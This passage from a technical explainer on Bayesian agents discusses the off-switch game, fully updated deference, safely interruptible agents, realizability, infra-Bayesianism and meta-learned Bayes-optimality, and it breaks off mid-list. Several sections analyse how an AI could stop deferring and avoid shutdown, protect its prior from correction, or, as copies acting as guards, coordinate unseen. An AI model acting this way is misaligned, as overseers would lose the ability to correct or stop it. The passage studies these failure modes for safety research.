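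Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Suppose the action has a 95% chance of being good, but the designers make the robot believe the chance is 60%, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot waits and earns an average of 0.75, whereas acting would have earned an average of 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

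#### What the human can see

In the basic game, the human knows the utility of the action. Even a robot that knew the human's utility function might need an off switch, because the human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't. If instead the robot sees something the human can't, even a human who reasons perfectly will sometimes make what the robot considers a mistake, and this counts towards ε. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players see only part of the situation.

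*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to environments with many states, where the agent repeatedly decides whether to act by itself or ask. The original game is the special case with one decision and nothing to gain afterwards. The agent defers because it has learned that asking leads to higher reward, not because of built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. Deference can therefore continue after the agent knows its goal, but only while the reward structure favours it.

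### Does deference fade as the agent learns?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an important limitation of their model, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's utility. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the human errs 10% of the time. A robot that is 60% confident that its action is right defers to the human. If it learns from watching people and becomes more than 90% confident, it stops deferring.

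A robot that can plan ahead may not defer even at 60%. Suppose it could investigate whether the action is good, as long as nobody switched it off first, with an error rate of δ and a reduction of $c$ in its payoff. This option is worth 0.6 − δ − $c$, compared with 0.6 − ε for waiting. The robot would rather avoid shutdown if δ + $c$ is below ε, which means its error rate must be lower than the human's by more than $c$.

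Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first must be wrong. Suppose a compromise between the other two would score 0.5 under either, while people left to themselves would score 0.7 under the right function. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But if the AI could score 1 once it knew the right function, it would do better still by avoiding shutdown and learning which function is right.

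Giving the AI uncertainty about the right utility function that it can never resolve won't keep it deferring to people. It defers because it believes that people's actions serve that function, but if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If people's actions reveal nothing about the function, the AI has no reason to expect them to do better than it would. It would then average over the remaining possible utility functions and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

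#### Replies to the objection

The objection is part of a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. One reply in defence of the uncertainty approach is that the real problem is a bad prior, and that fading deference is harmless if the agent learns what people really want. On this view, if the agent's prior gives some weight to what people really want, and it learns this from the evidence, there is no longer a reason to switch it off.

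Critics can accept this and still object, because an off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the prior. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI could choose the colour better by asking people, but it would still make paperclips. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its prior, just as a realistic agent has a reason to protect its goal.

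Another reply is that no agent will finish learning any time soon, and that deferring until then gives people time to develop something better. This is plausible while the agent makes more mistakes than people do about what they want. But the rule ε < 1 − $p$ depends on how reliable the agent *thinks* it is, so an overconfident agent could stop deferring long before it should.

Some people also consider it unreasonable to demand that a rational agent defer forever, however much it learns. According to Arbital, such an agent would have to believe that its reasoning about its own goal will reach the wrong answer, even after accounting for this belief, and that people trying to shut it down is a sign of that error. Arbital suggests that unusual decision theories might be able to represent such a belief, but it doesn't offer a working design. The off-switch theorem remains valid, but it justifies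 deference only while the agent expects to learn more from the human's decision than it could by itself.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Another approach is to design the learning process so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets a reward of 0. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although the designers consider the outdoor work more important.

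In their model, an interruption makes the agent follow a different policy for a while, such as "stop moving". The agent's actual policy is then

$$\theta_t I(h)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \left(1 - \theta_t I(h)\right) \pi(a \mid h)$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the interruption policy, and $I(h)$ the probability that the designers' rule calls for an interruption after history $h$. The number $\theta_t$ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from learning to behave optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. This resembles a mentor taking over, except that the agent isn't meant to learn a lesson from it.

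#### Q-learning and Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move on for a reward of 1. The second state also gives a reward of 1 per step, but operators can interrupt the agent there, and it gets 0 for that step. Without interruptions, the total discounted reward is 2 for moving on and 1.8 for staying. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the total for moving on falls below 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where operators cannot interrupt it.

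Two standard learning algorithms, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, respond differently to forced actions. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes next. A forced action therefore doesn't lower the estimate, and Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid the second state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa draw the next action for its calculation from its own policy.

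The proofs assume an MDP with finitely many states and no traps, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions can prevent this exploration, so $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and rise gradually.

#### What a general agent needs

Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility in general environments requires asymptotic optimality. AIXI lacks this property because it can stop exploring too soon, so they call it "not a good candidate". Failing this requirement doesn't prove that AIXI would resist interruption.

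They prove that an agent based on earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, in the weaker sense that its average loss approaches zero. The agent has a list of all these environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step $t$, it starts a burst of random actions with a probability of roughly $1/(2\sqrt{t})$, and the burst lasts about $\log t$ steps.

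The agent isn't Bayes-optimal, and the proof depends on its extra exploration, which is dangerous in a world with traps. The off switch is also unreliable at first. The theorem sets the probability that an attempted interruption works to $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, about 7% of attempts at the millionth step fail. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the switch could become reliable faster.

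They also assume that the reward function is correct and that interruptions are only a side effect of supervision. This makes sense when people interrupt a warehouse robot because of rain. But if people interrupt the robot because its goal is wrong, a learner that ignores interruptions will try the same thing again. The robot in the off-switch game would instead take the interruption as evidence against its plan.

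A robot that ignores future interruptions also doesn't prepare for them. If the operators shut the robot down every night at 2 a.m., they would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say this may need a completely different solution.

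## When the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses

The proofs for Mentee, the pessimistic agents and most of the other safeguards so far assume realizability, meaning that the true environment (or the true mentor) is among the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, the agent can still apply Bayes' rule, but it can become increasingly certain of something false.

### Certain and wrong

Suppose the left lever in the earlier example actually pays 60% of the time, but the program's only hypotheses are that it pays 80% of the time ("generous") or 20% ("stingy"). Each coin multiplies the odds of "generous" against "stingy" by 4, and each blank divides them by 4. After 60 coins and 40 blanks, the odds favour "generous" by $4^{20}$ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

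Both hypotheses are false, but "generous" fits the results better, and Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other. A statistician would see that something was wrong, because a lever that pays 80% of the time gives 60 coins or fewer in under one in 100,000 runs of a hundred pulls. The program, however, has no third hypothesis to shift its belief to.

If the right lever is known to pay 70% of the time, the program will keep pulling the left one because it expects 0.8 coins per pull. The left lever actually pays 0.6 on average, so the program's regret grows by 0.1 per pull. More data will almost certainly make it more confident in its estimate of 0.8.

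Having infinitely many hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the program starts with a uniform prior over fixed payout rates between 0 and 1, but the lever actually gives one coin, then two blanks, four coins, eight blanks, and so on. After 31 pulls, its estimated chance of a coin on the next pull is 67%, just before a run of 32 blanks. At the end of that run the estimate is 34%, just before 64 coins. The estimate never converges, and it is least accurate at the start of each run.

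Misplaced certainty also weakens the safeguards. If Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with β = 0.99 favoured the "generous" model by a trillion to one, it would keep only that model and have no worse one to plan against. In the off-switch game, a robot this sure that its action was good would defer only to a human who erred less than about once in a trillion decisions.

### Why AIXI's hypotheses don't include its own world

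AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any environment it considers, because its choices depend on values averaged over all of them. A world that contains AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating the player.

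A computable agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its computer is only part of the world, so it can't simulate the whole world in full detail. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be far too large for an agent to use.

When the environment contains other agents, an agent's hypotheses can exclude the true environment even if the world is very simple. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly choose heads or tails, and Alice tries to predict Bob's choice. Her method eventually learns to predict any opponent whose strategy belongs to a certain class. If Bob runs a copy of her method and always does the opposite of what it predicts, she is wrong every time. Bob's strategy is therefore outside that class, even though his program is only slightly longer than hers.

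Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the general difficulty. A strategy that does well against every opponent in a class may not belong to the class itself, so if both players use such strategies, at least one faces an opponent it hasn't considered. The search for a general and natural class that contains its own learners is known as the *grain of truth* problem. (A prior with a grain of truth is one for which realizability holds.)

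### Predicting the agent's actions too

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant *joint AIXI*. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the entire history, including the agent's actions.

This can go wrong in a very simple environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and the reward is the number it picked. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this rule. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number.

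The difference arises because a joint hypothesis can lose weight for predicting the *actions* badly, even if it is right about the environment. For example, the hypothesis "the agent always picks 1, and the reward equals the action" is right about the rewards, but Bayes' rule eliminates it as soon as the agent picks 0.

In the proof, an adversary chooses a harmful sequence of actions that no program can compute. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so we still don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

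If joint AIXI rescales its predicted probabilities so that they add up to 1, it eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to hold for environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

### Reflective oracles

Another repair changes what the agent and its hypotheses can compute. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed giving programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. Given such a program and a number $p$, the oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$ and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

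Random answers avoid the contradiction in Alice's case. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

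If AIXI's hypotheses are all programs with access to such an oracle, the Bayes-optimal agent for them can also be such a program. Its hypotheses can then include worlds containing agents like itself, so realizability can hold again. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented this in 2016 as a formal solution to the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak still describe the problem as open, despite the progress with reflective oracles, presumably because they don't consider a hypothesis class defined by an imaginary device natural enough.

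An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles with ever greater accuracy. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider this version of AIXI easier to approximate than the original. But this version still has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how a machine should reason about a world too big to simulate.

### An agent that doesn't assume it will follow its plan

AIXI plans its future actions without predicting them, so it assumes that it will carry out its plans. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into these rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly once inside.

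*Self-AIXI* does predict them. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give it two mixtures: the usual ξ over environments, and a second one, ζ, over policies it might be following. It updates ζ by observing its own actions, and then chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as ζ predicts. The agent optimises only one step at a time. But each choice is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and it becomes new evidence about how the agent behaves. The agent therefore comes to expect better choices from itself, which can make more ambitious actions worthwhile.

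Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers and the agent satisfies a technical condition about how it values actions it doesn't take. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

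Wyeth argues that reflective oracles can satisfy the first condition, but that the second essentially assumes the conclusion. His example is an agent that could swim to a better island. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, so it jumps. Self-AIXI jumps only if it predicts that it will probably swim once it's in the water. If it puts the chance at 40%, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

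The same self-doubt could keep the robot out of the radioactive rooms. Wyeth thinks there may be an unavoidable trade-off, because an agent that simply trusts its plans can't account for the possibility that something might corrupt its actions. He tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing in this way, but he has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

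### Worlds that contain copies of the agent

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself start out independent of its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each describing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe can be among the hypotheses. The agent's own actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do.

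This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $5 - 4q$ from defecting. It cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself, for which $q$ is close to 1.

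Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior based on program length favours such similarities. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, it takes about 2,000 to describe a universe's two agents if they are unrelated and equally complex, but little more than 1,000 if they are copies. They also prove that, if their agents have a grain of truth, the agents converge on behaviour that is nearly optimal for each according to its own beliefs, including those about similarity.

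Cooperation between copies can also be harmful. Cohen warns about using advanced agents as guards, and guards that are copies of each other might coordinate without exchanging messages.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Enlarging the set of hypotheses until it includes the true environment gives guarantees only for agents with unrealistic computing power. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a different approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). It is meant for agents whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider, or may contain something that predicts their actions. Its hypotheses don't have to describe the whole environment.

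An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution for what follows each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give a *set* of distributions, with no weights to show which is more likely. This represents Knightian uncertainty. The set has to be closed and convex, so it also contains every mixture of its members, and is then known as a *credal set*. The environment may use a different member at each step, and may choose it in response to what the agent has done. The agent evaluates a policy by its worst case,

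$$V(\pi) = \min_{P \in \Psi(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}]$$

where $\Psi(\pi)$ is the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows under policy $\pi$, and it chooses the policy with the highest such value.

For example, "the left lever pays between 50% and 70% of the time" is true of the lever that pays 60%, and also of a lever whose rate varies between 55% and 65% for reasons the agent will never understand. If the right lever pays 70%, the agent compares this with the left lever's worst case of 50% and correctly pulls right. But if the right lever pays 55%, the agent still pulls right and loses 0.05 coins per pull.

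The agent can also have several such hypotheses and give them ordinary prior weights. It averages where it has grounds to assign probabilities and plans for the worst case where it doesn't. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but each of its models describes the environment completely.

#### Betting against a predictor

Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A very good predictor knows the answers and picks which question to ask. A player wins \$1.10 for a correct bet and loses \$1 for a wrong one.

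A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is independent of how they will bet expects to win an average of 5 cents a round. But the predictor can ask a question they will get wrong unless they would be right about both, which happens only a quarter of the time. They therefore lose an average of 47.5 cents a round. If none of their hypotheses allows for such a predictor, they will never learn that it is causing their losses.

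An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that specifies the chance of each answer but leaves open how the predictor picks the question. In the worst case under this hypothesis, betting leads to a loss, so the agent declines to bet and gets 0.

### An update that keeps plans consistent

It is harder to say how such an agent should learn. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and then planning for the worst updated one, can make the agent abandon a good plan.

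A variant of an example by the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows the problem. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets a coin. If not, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow. It then has to bet on red or black, and gets a coin if the bet is right.

| | Worst case for red | Worst case for black | Choice |
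|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 | black |
| After "not yellow", Bayes' rule applied to each distribution | 1/3 | 0 | red |
| After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update (before rescaling) | 1/3 | 2/3 | black |

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with any of the 60 black and yellow balls, whatever their proportions. A plan to bet on red may win with only the 30 red balls, since there may be no yellow ones. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule makes black very unlikely in the case where nearly all of the 60 are yellow. The agent then switches to red, although it could foresee this news when it planned to bet on black.

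The infra-Bayesian update also keeps track of what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow. A world with many yellow balls is bad for a bet on black but was good for the plan as a whole, and the two effects cancel. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe how this works. Each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda P, b)$, where $P$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ a scale factor and $b$ a fixed amount of value. The pair assigns the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] + b$ to a reward function $f$ on histories. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair becomes

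$$(\lambda P, \, b) \;\to\; \left(\lambda P_L, \;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[g \cdot 1_{\text{not } L}]\right)$$

Here $P_L$ is the part of $P$ in which $L$ happens, and $g$ gives the reward in each history. The second term adds the expected reward from the histories the observation has ruled out. The agent then rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, the result is ordinary Bayesian updating.

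The agent's new beliefs therefore depend on its reward function and on outcomes that can no longer happen, whereas in ordinary Bayesian theory an agent can update its beliefs about the world without considering what it wants.

### What such an agent can learn

Regret needs a new definition if the environment can choose freely from a set. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the best action in the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. If $M(a)$ is the set of distributions for action $a$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

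$$T \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \; - \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right]$$

for the most harmful environment that is consistent with $M$. They don't use the best action in hindsight, because in some of these problems the regret by that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode, whatever the algorithm.

This is less pessimistic than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If a lever has a fixed 60% chance of paying out, the hypotheses "it pays at least 30% of the time" and "it pays at least 55% of the time" are both true. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis must earn about 0.55 per pull in the long run, because earning less would give it high regret under the second.

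Kosoy had studied slot machines of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). For the linear version, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows with the square root of $T$, as the earlier bound did, but less steeply with the number of parameters the agent has to learn. They also cover MDPs in which the environment picks each transition from a set. If an episode lasts $H$ steps and there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most about

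$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\, T}$$

if we ignore constant and logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the bound on the average loss falls below the maximum reward for an episode only after about 1.6 million episodes. Each episode starts afresh, so the result doesn't cover traps whose effects last beyond one episode.

The algorithm behind these bounds isn't efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a linear problem in which the set of actions and the set of outcomes are each a ball in some number of dimensions. The efficient algorithm's regret also grows roughly with the square root of $T$. In a simpler version, the agent keeps a region of results it considers possible, picks the action with the best worst case in that region, and enlarges the region if the average result falls outside it. The agent therefore starts out optimistic and becomes more cautious only when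 the evidence requires it.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as having the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, or having the actions form a general shape with flat faces. In another example, finding the best action is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still computationally hard.

### A slot machine with a trap

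Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In one test, it had to choose between two arms without knowing which was which. One gave a coin 70% of the time and the other 30%. In *risky* worlds, but not in *safe* ones, each pull of the 70% arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such probability and planned for the worse case. Both kinds of agent treated the two arrangements of the arms as equally likely. The "greedy" Bayesian agent always took the action with the highest expected reward at that step, ignoring the value of what it might learn.

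| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian that expects 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling had a catastrophe rate of 0.645 and a median regret of 595.2, little better than the greedy agent with the wrong prior.

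The reported regrets fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, and runs of 100 pulls. A catastrophe loses the agent 1,000, or 10 per pull on average, so a pull of the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. An agent that considers the world only 1% likely to be risky values the trapped arm at 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6. This is more than the other arm's 0.3, so it keeps pulling the trapped arm. It learns about the trap only when a catastrophe happens, and the chance of this within 100 pulls is 63%, close to the observed catastrophe rate.

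The experiment shows what a bad prior can do, but it doesn't test an agent whose hypotheses exclude the true environment, because the Bayesian agent gave the risky world a weight of 1%. By the same calculation, a greedy Bayesian avoids the higher-reward arm if it gives the risky world a probability above 4%. A designer who chose 5% would therefore have got nearly the same caution without any new theory, though the infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage that nobody had to choose that probability.

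That advantage comes with lower reward in safe worlds. A median regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It never learned that the better arm was harmless, because it avoided the pulls that could have shown this.

In another test, the agent knew only that one arm gave a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%. It always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. Its worst-case average was higher than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of a particular pair of rates. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would have pulled the same arm.

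This work appeared at a workshop as a proof of concept. The problems had no states, few possible outcomes and very small sets of hypotheses, and the agent's regret still grew in proportion to time. It is therefore unclear whether the approach would work for an agent that has to plan over many steps.

### How detailed do the hypotheses have to be?

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. The true environment no longer has to match a complete hypothesis, but at least one of the agent's sets of possible environments must contain it, and that set must be narrow enough to guide a choice.

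Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. It could describe its own movements and the objects around it with ordinary probabilities, and use sets of distributions for people, whose behaviour is harder to predict and may change in response to the robot. Defenders of the approach argue that this is much easier than modelling everyone in the house exactly.

Critics suspect that useful hypotheses would still need an unrealistic amount of detail. Planning for the worst case makes this worry more serious. If the robot's hypothesis allows that the house might burn down whatever the robot does, the worst case for every action is a fire, and all actions look equally bad. To choose between actions, the robot needs a hypothesis that limits how much can go wrong after each one, including in ways nobody has thought of. But if the limits are too tight, the hypothesis may be false, and then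 the guarantee no longer applies.

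## How far trained systems behave like Bayes-optimal agents

Some of the results so far apply to any learner. For example, neither AIXI nor a trained network can safely choose between *a* and *b* without outside knowledge. But most of the theorems describe an agent that updates explicit hypotheses by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected value. Developers rarely build systems this way. They usually adjust the weights of a neural network until it performs well, without writing down a prior.

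We need a reason to think a trained system behaves like a Bayes-optimal agent before we apply a theorem about such agents to it. The reason might be that someone designed the system to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, that its training rewards that policy, or that large networks favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI does.

### What each approximation gives up

Exact planning is intractable because the number of possible beliefs grows too fast, so every practical method drops something:

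| Method | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search over beliefs | Explicit beliefs, and plans that count future learning | Most of the possible futures |
| Bonus for uncertainty | Explicit beliefs | Plans that count future learning |
| Training a network with memory across many tasks | High average reward on the training tasks | An explicit prior, and any guarantee on other kinds of task |

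*Tree search* follows the theory most closely. The planner simulates a sample of the futures that could follow each action, including what it would learn in them, and picks the action with the best average outcome. More simulation brings its choice closer to the Bayes-optimal one. If it can't look far ahead, it explores too little, like the planner that looked only one or two pulls ahead.

Giving weight to uncertainty as well as reward, through a *bonus*, takes less computation. Ma and Lee tested a planner with a fixed belief and such a bonus on a task called Loop, where the agent chooses between two circular routes of five steps each, one paying 2 per round and the other 1. Over 1,000 steps, the better route yields 400 and the worse one 200. The planner with the bonus averaged 395 and Thompson sampling 377, but a planner with a fixed belief and no bonus averaged only 233, probably because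 it settled for the worse route in most runs.

The bonus is a proxy for the value of information, and it can fail where the value of information itself wouldn't. With one common prior, Ma and Lee's measure of uncertainty depends on how much the observed rewards vary. In a deterministic environment the rewards don't vary, so the measure can vanish while the agent still has a lot to learn. Ma and Lee also prove that a confidently wrong prior can keep their agent choosing the worse of two arms, which can happen to a Bayes-optimal agent too.

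Both methods need a list of hypotheses and a way to update them. Nobody knows how to write such a list for a system that browses the web or fixes software.

### Training tasks as a prior

The third method, *meta-learning* or learning to learn, doesn't need a list. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes how training on a distribution of related tasks gives a model shared knowledge, which acts as the prior when it learns a new task from a few examples.

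Suppose developers train a network on many slot machines, half generous and half stingy, to predict whether the next pull will give a coin. On 1,000 machines, the first pull of the left lever gives about 500 coins, 400 from generous machines and 100 from stingy ones. On the machines that gave a coin, a second pull of the same lever gives about 340 more, 320 from generous machines and 20 from stingy ones. That is 68% of the 500 machines, so the network's average error is lowest if it predicts 68% after a first coin. Bayes' rule gives the same number, but the network can learn it from frequencies alone, without any concept of a generous lever.

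A similar argument applies to actions. A network with memory maps histories to actions, so it is a policy in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its average reward over many training tasks estimates its value under a prior that weights each environment by how often it occurs in training. If training finds the policy with the highest average reward, that policy is Bayes-optimal for this prior. It will explore, because trying the left lever first and then reacting to the result earns more reward than always pulling the same lever.

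This also explains how a network could avoid a trap without a mentor. It may have fallen into similar traps thousands of times in simulation, where the damage wasn't real.

However, the argument holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. It also gives little information about how the network handles hypotheses that are rare in training. A network trained on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of never meeting a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, and so of getting no practice in taking it into account. Ignoring such a hypothesis barely reduces average reward, but the guarantees for pessimistic agents depend on hypotheses with weights this small, such as the doomsday twin. A network could therefore be very close to Bayes-optimal on average and still lack the caution that the theorems establish.

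### Comparing a trained network with the ideal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the argument in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of the Bayes-optimal agent. Networks from separate training runs behaved differently at first but converged on the same behaviour.

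Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two agents' memories. For a bandit whose arms each give a fixed reward or nothing, the Bayes-optimal agent only has to store how often each arm gave each result. They trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the Bayes-optimal agent's memory, then checked whether the translated memory led to the same output. It did, with very little error. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the network stores more than it needs. For example, the coin-flip sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a Bayesian with the same belief, but they can leave the network in two different states.

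Memories are weaker evidence here than outputs. Even untrained networks often had memories that translated well, because a large recurrent network retains some information about nearly all of its inputs.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applies the same translation test to networks with an extra module that learns to make predictions, and reports that their internal states match Bayes-optimal beliefs more closely. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) disputes the Bayesian description, and argues that networks acquire useful mechanisms from meta-learning, not a prior for simplicity.

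The 2020 experiments are good evidence that training *can* produce Bayes-optimal behaviour, but the tasks were tiny. After 20 pulls of two such arms, only 1,771 combinations of coins and blanks are possible. Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy or training may not reach it, and that we would need further study to know what kind of suboptimal policy results.

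### Bayes-adaptive training of a language model

A language model usually works through a maths problem in writing before it answers, and developers can train it by rewarding correct answers. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this training gives the model no particular reason to test an idea and drop it if it fails, because it can earn full reward by memorising the answers to the training problems. When they limited a model's responses to 32 tokens, it learned to output only the answer. Its accuracy on the training problems eventually matched that of a model with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems.

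Zhang and colleagues use a binary tree of depth $T$ to illustrate the value of tracking beliefs. One of the tree's $2^T$ leaves holds a reward of 1, each leaf is equally likely to be the one, and the agent can return to the root after a wrong guess. An agent that remembers which leaves it has ruled out always finds the reward eventually, so its expected return is 1. They prove that the best memoryless policy has an expected return of only $1/2^T$, or 1/1,024 at depth 10.

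The gap is this large because the proof allows the memoryless policy only one descent. If that policy could also return to the root and chose at random at each fork, it would find the reward within 1,024 attempts about 63% of the time. The agent with memory would still do better, needing about 513 attempts on average and never more than 1,024. But the exponential advantage is over a policy that gets a single descent or always repeats the same one.

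#### How the training works

Their method, BARL (Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning), treats each plausible answer as a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward:

1. The model writes five solutions to a training problem. Their answers, together with the true answer, are the hypotheses.
2. Each step of reasoning gets a reward equal to the increase in the model's probability of giving the true answer. Each hypothesis predicts a different reward, namely the increase in the probability of *its* answer.
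3. The hypothesis with answer $y_i$ gets a weight proportional to

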